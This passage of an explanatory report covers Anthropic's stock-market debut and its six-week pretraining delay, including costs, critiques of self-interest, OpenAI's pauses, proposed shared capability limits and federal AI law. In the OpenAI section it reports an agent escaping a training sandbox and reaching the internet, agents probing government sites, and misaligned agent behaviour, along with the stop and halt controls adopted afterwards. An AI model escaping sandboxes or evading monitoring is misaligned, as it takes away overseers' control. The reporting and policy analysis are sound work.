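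Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, their first day of trading, and reached $114.99. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the company's value at that point above $2 trillion. The shares closed at just over $97, and Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put the value at $1.3 trillion. The fall in the share price explains less than half of the difference between the two valuations. The rest probably comes from different ways of counting shares, such as whether to include those that staff have a right to acquire later.

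The next day the shares traded around $86, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*. The following week they fell as low as $73.85, well below the offer price.

Analysts and reporters gave several reasons for the fall:

- Investors widely treat Anthropic as a stand-in for the whole AI industry, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026), and AI shares in general were falling at the time.
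- Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Shares Plunge Over 9% After Record IPO Debut* (2026) mentioned concern about a valuation of roughly 40 times annual sales.
- On 23 November other AI shares recovered but Anthropic's did not. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, pointed to the company's governance and to the supply of shares.

The multiple of 40 is less alarming than it sounds, because Anthropic has grown so fast. It roughly matches a $1.3 trillion valuation divided by twice the company's revenue for the first half of 2026. At the third quarter's pace, the same valuation is about 19 times annual sales.

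Anthropic's shares began to recover before Amodei's essay. On Friday 27 November they gained 10.98%, their best day since the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). On Monday 30 November, the day of the essay, they opened roughly 7% higher, Nolan reported, and closed up 15.86%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The closing price of $106.45 was their highest so far, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 3 December they reached a record $123.18.

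Headlines in Fortune and Europa Press linked Monday's rise to the delay. The delay may have caused it, but one day's move is not enough to show that.

It was only the seventh day of public trading in Anthropic's shares. Analysts normally judge whether an announcement moved a share price by comparing that day's change with the shares' usual movements, but Anthropic's trading history was too short to establish what was usual. The shares had risen 11% the previous trading day without any such announcement.

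Other companies' shares rose too. The Nasdaq Composite, a broad index with many technology companies, gained 1.45%. 24/7 Wall St. listed gains of more than 10% that day for the internet security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks and for Seagate, which makes data storage, though none of the three had delayed an AI model. The same page summarised a podcast in which Mike Wilson of Morgan Stanley declared the autumn's market correction over and recommended buying.

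Other news about Anthropic could also have raised its shares. Rumours about encryption had spread over the weekend, and investors who believed them may have concluded that Anthropic had an extraordinary model. Later that day the company published its lattice research. More than half of the day's gain came after the market opened, when investors had already had a chance to react to the delay. The record high on 3 December came as investors were weighing the industry's push for new encryption, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

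A safer conclusion is that the delay did not frighten investors enough to outweigh the day's other news. By Bhuiyan's valuation, Monday's rise added nearly $200 billion to the company's value on paper. Investors who expected the delay to do serious commercial damage could easily have sold, but too few did to bring the price down.

Investors may become less patient with the delay if Anthropic still has no date for its held models when many locked-up shares reach the market. A lock-up is an agreement that stops existing shareholders from selling for a set time after a listing. By 2 December the shares had gained 34% in a week, but Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, warned about sales by insiders and the end of lock-ups.

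Amodei did not say when Anthropic made the decisions on pretraining and releases, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had made either before it sold its shares. Investors who paid $83 a share have had little reason to complain so far, since the price has gone up.

### What a late model puts at risk

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) took the figures from a securities filing of 2 November. Revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third.

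Stan gives revenue of $16.2 billion for the first half of the year, which makes it possible to work out the quarters:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Increase on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | About $4.7 billion | – |
| Second | About $11.5 billion | About $6.8 billion |
| Third | $17 billion | About $5.5 billion |

Growth slowed in both dollars and percentages even though Anthropic released three top models that quarter, so releasing fewer would hardly help.

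The six-week delay could lower Anthropic's revenue in each later quarter by roughly 16% at most, or about $4 billion out of a $25 billion quarter. This estimate assumes that revenue would otherwise have kept growing by 47% a quarter and that the delay pushes all of that growth back by six weeks. The actual loss should be much smaller, because Anthropic is still selling its current models and much of its growth comes from customers using them more. The loss could be larger than the estimate only if customers moved to a competitor during the delay and did not come back.

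Anthropic can afford a loss of that size for a while. After an operating profit in the second quarter, it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. The money it has just raised could cover operating losses of that size for decades. Its net losses were much larger, at $23.3 billion for the quarter and $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but most of the quarter's loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. Stan attributes much of the nine-month loss to a one-off charge.

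The greater risk comes from Anthropic's future spending commitments, which total about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace, so the company can meet them comfortably only if it keeps growing fast for years. A single six-week delay does little to increase this risk. Repeated delays could increase it more, and so could a long release pause, because Anthropic has already paid to train the models it is not selling.

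These commitments will also put pressure on the decision in January. Amodei promised to wait longer if the safety work was unfinished, and each extra week would delay the next product of a growing company with very large bills. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has some legal room to put its public purpose ahead of quick returns, but it still has to pay for its computing contracts.

### How the measures could help Anthropic

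Anthropic could lose much more of its lead through a theft of the next model's weights than through the delay. If the company were nine months ahead of a Chinese developer and a thief gave that developer the weights, the developer would have an equally good model at once. Six weeks is about 15% of nine months, so by this simple estimate the delay would protect as much of the lead as it gives up if it reduced the chance of such a theft by 15 percentage points.

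That would be a lot to expect from six weeks of security work. But if Lifland's estimate is right and the delay sets Anthropic back only two or three days of progress, a reduction of about one percentage point would be enough. The calculation also leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model and the protection the same work gives to later models. However, it assumes that a theft would end the lead for good, and a thief who took the weights would not necessarily learn how to train the next model. On balance, the case for the delay as ordinary business insurance is fairly good.

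The release pause also protects Anthropic against having to withdraw a model. An attack carried out with a Claude model could lead to another government order like the one that made Fable 5 unavailable to customers in June. Anthropic loses some sales when it launches late, but withdrawing a model would also damage customers' trust.

It is harder to show that caution attracts business customers. Amodei wrote in his essay that a company's responsible practices "sometimes" influence customers as they do recruits, but he gave no example of a customer who chose Anthropic for that reason. Businesses do at least seem worried about AI agents. On 30 November the chief executive of Rubrik, which sells backup and recovery software, told investors that companies' own agents could go "rogue" and that this risk was helping to sell its products, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Rubrik's shares still fell after its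 results. Its chief executive has an obvious reason to talk up the danger, and businesses that buy its software might keep using whichever model is most capable.

Recruitment is a stronger argument, given Amodei's account of how many people joined because of some responsible practice. Anthropic needs a reputation for responsibility now that prominent safety researchers have broken with it, and the delay gives people who are undecided about the company a concrete example of such a practice. But it may put off engineers who joined to build the most capable models, especially those Anthropic is moving to other work.

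Amodei also acknowledged that Anthropic can give up only so much of its lead. He wrote that his "Race to the Top" works best when the company setting the example is in front, although it still works to some extent when it is not. If a delay lost Anthropic its lead, it would therefore have less influence over the companies it wants to persuade, so Amodei has a safety reason as well as a commercial one to keep delays short.

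### The charge of self-interest

A short delay may do Anthropic little harm, so some critics see Amodei's larger campaign for slower AI as good business. A leading company benefits if everyone has to slow down, because rivals have less chance to overtake it. It also benefits from rules that it already follows and its rivals do not.

Karpf made this argument in September about Amodei's first essay. He accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought it came second to commercial ambition. He cited the planned stock-market listing as evidence, writing that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also wrote that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He noted that Amodei wanted the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic was already doing.

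He also doubted that embedded evaluators would restrain the company. He argued that bank supervisors are effective because the government places them in banks and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who worked in Anthropic's offices for a fifth of an Anthropic salary, he said, would eventually apply for a job there. He compared the arrangement to the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

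*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) makes the related criticism that big American labs are warning about risks just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. Amazon's Ergo now puts similar pressure on prices from inside the United States.

Amodei's proposals could hurt open-weight models. He wants a government agency to be able to block a model that passes a capability threshold without safety and security to match. A company that keeps its weights private can meet that requirement with classifiers, monitoring and secure computers, but these don't work for published weights because anyone who downloads them can remove the filters. The rule could therefore ban most open-weight models above the threshold, even if it never mentioned them. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls on China, which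 make it harder for Anthropic's Chinese competitors to get advanced chips.

Some replies defend Amodei's motives. The newsletter writer saanyaojha did not believe the charge that Amodei was stoking fear to protect his market position. The post, *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, was about an earlier essay and described him as someone close to the technology who felt obliged to warn people. Karpf partly agrees, so the disagreement is mainly about whether Amodei's sincerity should reassure anyone.

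The terms of his November proposals are better evidence. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, reported several that an established company would not obviously want:

- **State laws.** Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Large companies usually prefer one national rule that overrides the states.
- **Lawsuits.** He wrote that obeying the rules should not protect AI companies from liability for harm.
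- **Blocked training.** The agency could stop a company from training a model for its own use, as well as from releasing one. Parekh called this close to a "license to train".

The last of these would affect the most advanced companies first. The developer of a cheaper model could carry on as before until that model reached the threshold, and catch up while Anthropic waited for approval. In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh noted that thresholds would also harm chipmakers such as Nvidia less, since they do not directly reduce demand for chips.

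Anthropic may not have a lead to protect. Karpf wrote in September that it was winning the AI race, but by late October Artificial Analysis ranked a Google model first. In that case, a rule that slowed every company equally would preserve Google's advantage.

The voluntary measures also address part of Karpf's criticism. When he wrote, Anthropic had promised to let evaluators in but had not delayed a new generation of models. It has since delayed one without any law requiring it. But the order of events also fits his account of Amodei's priorities, because Anthropic completed its listing 11 days before it told the public about the delay. Its 14-day waiting period fits that account too, because it is far shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone.

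The criticism about open-weight models is the hardest to answer because people can remove the safeguards from these models, but restricting them would also help Anthropic sell access to Claude. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict of interest by having an agency without ties to the leading companies set the threshold, and by basing it on what a model can do, regardless of who made it or what it costs.

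## Whether other companies and lawmakers will follow

Anthropic's measures apply only to Anthropic, so their effect on the field depends on what others do. Amodei expects competition to push other companies to copy good practices, and he wants Congress to write some of them into law.

### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei describes several ways one careful company could improve the rest. Others can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and its public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. Its good practices also attract recruits, which gives the companies that lose those recruits a reason to adopt the same practices.

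Customers and the press can add to the pressure. A bank might ask its AI supplier why it has no outside evaluators when Anthropic does, and a journalist might ask the same thing in public. Nobody has to organise this, and Amodei compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

Companies competing for recruits should be more willing to adopt practices that require small sacrifices. Hosting embedded evaluators means giving up some secrecy and office space. Delaying pretraining could make a company lose its place in the rankings, which is a large sacrifice for a few recruits.

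Amodei says the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that leading also speeds up the field, and Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once. It races towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in order to lead on safety, and its rivals speed up in both races. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad bargain if even the winner's safety practices are inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

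Mowshowitz likes the story about recruits but worries that people who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they hardly care about. A rival would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

In the essay, Amodei partly concedes the main objection, writing that Anthropic has handled the tension imperfectly but that its record supports the strategy. He adds that faster progress has made the trade-off sharper, so the company now needs to slow down. The November measures are in effect his best reply, since they hold Anthropic back in one race while it continues the other. That reply is weaker if the pretraining delay sets progress back by only two or three days, as the AI Futures Project estimates.

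### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause more than three months before Anthropic announced its delay. Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) reported that on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's new safeguards to the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident.

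OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened and tested its research environments. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* that the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, although smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI also moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

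Astra still reached the public soon afterwards. By 11 September, customers were using the model so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent escaped a training sandbox and gained limited internet access. KQED reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that this was the company's second pause in three months.

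During this pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI called that an aspiration because it does not yet know how to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

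More concrete changes followed in November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reported that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. Staff can also halt a research model, which cuts off its output within 35 seconds.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
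|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hugging Face incident; signs of critical hacking ability in Astra | An agent's escape from a training sandbox | No incident, according to Amodei; a higher safety standard for the next models |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models, and the largest planned run | Training and testing of the most capable models | The start of pretraining for the next generation |
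| Length | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| What changed | Tighter research environments | Training without internet access, automatic stops, and a 35-second halt | Work on security, data and training tasks continues |

OpenAI stopped work already under way because something had gone wrong. Anthropic did much the same when it suspended some of its reinforcement learning over the summer. With the November delay, however, Anthropic is trying to fix problems before it starts, which should be cheaper than interrupting a run and leaving thousands of chips without their planned work.

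OpenAI's pauses are poor evidence for the "Race to the Top". The escape is enough to explain the second pause, even though Amodei published his first essay eight days before that pause.

### What rivals have done since 30 November

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a company would first have to show that it had enough safeguards.

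Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal does not give a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking the rules. Parekh added that it does not include a waiting period or a role for government either. So OpenAI has endorsed the general idea of pacing without copying any of Anthropic's new measures.

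The day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited AI's help for Gemini's latest gains, Constantin reported. In October, according to Decrypt, the company had not yet seen a significant speed-up in its progress. If AI has since become a major help to its researchers, Google would lose more from a speed limit on such work now than in October.

Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI do not appear to have announced a matching delay or waiting period in the five days after the essay. Musk welcomed Amodei's call for pacing in September, but supporting the idea is much easier than holding back a model.

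On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a record of how well the company's models did in pretraining. He was responding to OpenAI, which had published its own record, going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that companies rarely share such data. This looks like a small "Race to the Top" in which OpenAI moved first.

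### How to measure a shared limit

Alongside the data, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies commit to common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that he suggested perplexity as the shared measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Averaging over many tokens gives the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity:

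loss = average of −ln *p*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower scores. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be.

The scores are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 130 on a passage, but one company splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 200. Their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.65, although the models predict the passage equally well. Anthropic would therefore appear closer to any limit set per token. Companies could solve this by measuring loss per character on the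 same text.

Kaplan's objections are harder to fix. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that a limit based on it would miss whatever the model learns later. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he compared four OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal scores for overall ability:

| Models | Pretraining loss | Overall ability |
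|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also argued that a company could easily worsen its loss score without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments to keep free of flaws.

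Anthropic has a commercial reason to dislike a measure that could make its models look closer to the limit, but the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is still a good argument. Pachocki allowed for other measurements alongside perplexity, so the two companies may not disagree much. Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks these measures could work alongside Amodei's waiting period.

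### Why competitors may need the government's help

Even if all the companies agreed on a measure, each would be tempted to cheat. Two rivals might both prefer to slow down together, yet each would gain most if only the other slowed down, and neither can easily see what the other is training. OpenAI similarly wants shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind.

Companies that agree to delay their models together could also get into legal trouble. Competition regulators are suspicious of rivals who agree to limit output or delay new products, because customers usually end up paying more for less. A government can exempt safety agreements, or it can impose the same rule on all the companies so that they do not need an agreement.

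Pachocki's proposal may partly avoid the legal problem because, as Kaplan describes it, each company could adopt the common limits on its own. But a company can also abandon a promise it made on its own when a rival gets ahead.

Altman raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause with staff in September, Siddiqui reported. Around the same time, he backed independent auditors and shared standards, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. By October he was explaining to employees three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information predicted in *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* that he would soon find out how hard it is to pace the technology, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

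### The five principles Amodei wants in law

Amodei's outline for a federal law has five principles, and he presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following them. The correspondence is loose in places:

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Limited staff use of one model while testing continued |
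| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or testers they license, examine frontier models; the government can block a release, internal use or training | Has paused general release by its own decision |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives outsiders access close to an employee's | Has let in METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones | Plans to wait 14 days, as an experiment |
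| Pacing the frontier | An agency blocks models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety and security | Has delayed pretraining until it is satisfied with its safety and security |

The main difference between Anthropic's pause and the proposed law is who decides. Anthropic can end its pause whenever it thinks its classifiers are good enough. Under the proposed law, the government could overrule the company through a defined process that Amodei hopes would prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

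The speed limit has to separate ordinary use of AI from the dangerous kind, and Amodei proposes the waiting period as a way to do this. Anthropic has for years used models to write code that filters data and to make its chips' calculations more efficient. At the other extreme, a future model might build its successor without human involvement or understanding, and that successor might do the same. Amodei calls this "full" recursive self-improvement and thinks no company should attempt it.

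A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would be about four to six times as long as Anthropic's 14-day wait, and its effect on research would increase by even more. If a company finishes a much better model every six weeks, a 14-day wait keeps its researchers from using its newest model for only a third of the time. With a 60-day wait, they could never use the newest model, because the company would finish the next one before the wait ended. They would always be one or two models behind, and usually two with a 90-day wait. An agency could also make the wait much longer.

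That makes the trial a limited test of the law. Anthropic can learn how to keep a new model out of capabilities research and where staff find loopholes, but in two weeks it will not learn much about working permanently with older models.

### The prospects in Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and take control in January. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill and that some senators want a special committee on AI. Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action in August, before Amodei's first essay.

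Even if Congress supported all five principles, a bill would need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. State AI laws are a likely point of conflict. Trump signed an order in 2025 to curtail them, but Amodei wants to keep most of them.

Anthropic could begin pretraining in the same month that the new Congress convenes, so a federal law will almost certainly come too late to affect that run, though states could move faster. Amodei wants his principles to apply to state and foreign laws too, and he wants to strengthen the kind of rules that California and New York have already passed.

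The White House has encouraged at least one of the practices. Amodei writes that its Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of AI companies signed, called for the whole industry to take steps similar to embedding evaluators. This is the best sign so far that others may follow Anthropic, though companies that signed the accord may still not let evaluators in.

### Limits on computing power or on unsafe models

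Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how a government should slow AI down. Amodei wants an agency to block models whose safety and security have not kept up with their abilities. Lifland favours a limit on the computing power companies can use for AI research and development.

A computing limit would leave researchers with fewer chips for experiments. It would also restrict AI models that do research, because they need chips to run. This would slow even the research that continues during a pretraining delay. An agency would have to count chips and check how they were used, but it would not have to judge how safe any model was.

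But checking what the chips are doing could be difficult. In reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when it serves customers, so a company could disguise training as ordinary use. Researchers can also find methods that need less computing. A computing limit also slows a careful company as much as a careless one, whereas the thresholds Amodei prefers reward safer models.

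That advantage disappears if the agency cannot tell whether a model is safe. Anthropic's own staff have trouble judging this, as the bacteriophage trial showed, and an agency would have to assess the same evidence while a company's lawyers argued over it. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

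A government could use both methods. A computing limit would slow every company while an agency learned to judge safety, and the agency could then relax the limit for companies that passed its tests.

### A full pause and the problem of China

The AI Futures Project would prefer to stop AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks China will probably have to slow down too. A pause would allow more time and show China that the United States was serious. If talks failed and China's leaders were determined to race, the Project would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without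 losing the race.

In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that it might be good to start with domestic regulation, before any international deal.

Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety, and praised the White House for setting up a hotline with Beijing to report AI incidents. He also wants to slow China's AI development. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which deal with chip exports and security.

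In September, Amodei thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, but he puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Even if the United States used its whole lead for safety work, it would have less time than he hoped for unless China also slowed down or the lead grew.

The research organisation Forethought offers a solution to this problem. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the more important American advantage is in computing power, where the United States leads China by about nine to one. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart and, with models of equal ability, could do research about 1.9 times as fast. On those figures, research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power, so an American company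 that halved its research computing would still work about 1.3 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. It could use the other half for safety, security or customers.

Parrack also thinks slowing down may set companies back less than it seems. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and it has notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned behaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might have prevented some of these problems. It would also give companies time to protect their model weights.

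Parrack considers several ways the argument could fail. China could pool its computing power in one project while American companies keep theirs separate, which would shrink or reverse any single company's advantage. Export controls could also fail, and then the nine-to-one ratio would not last. These risks are serious, but a country faces them whether it races or slows down.

The argument applies less well to Anthropic alone. The United States may have enough computing power to slow down without falling behind, but Anthropic has no nine-to-one advantage over Google or OpenAI. Parrack's figures therefore support a rule for all American companies much more strongly than they support a longer delay by one of them.
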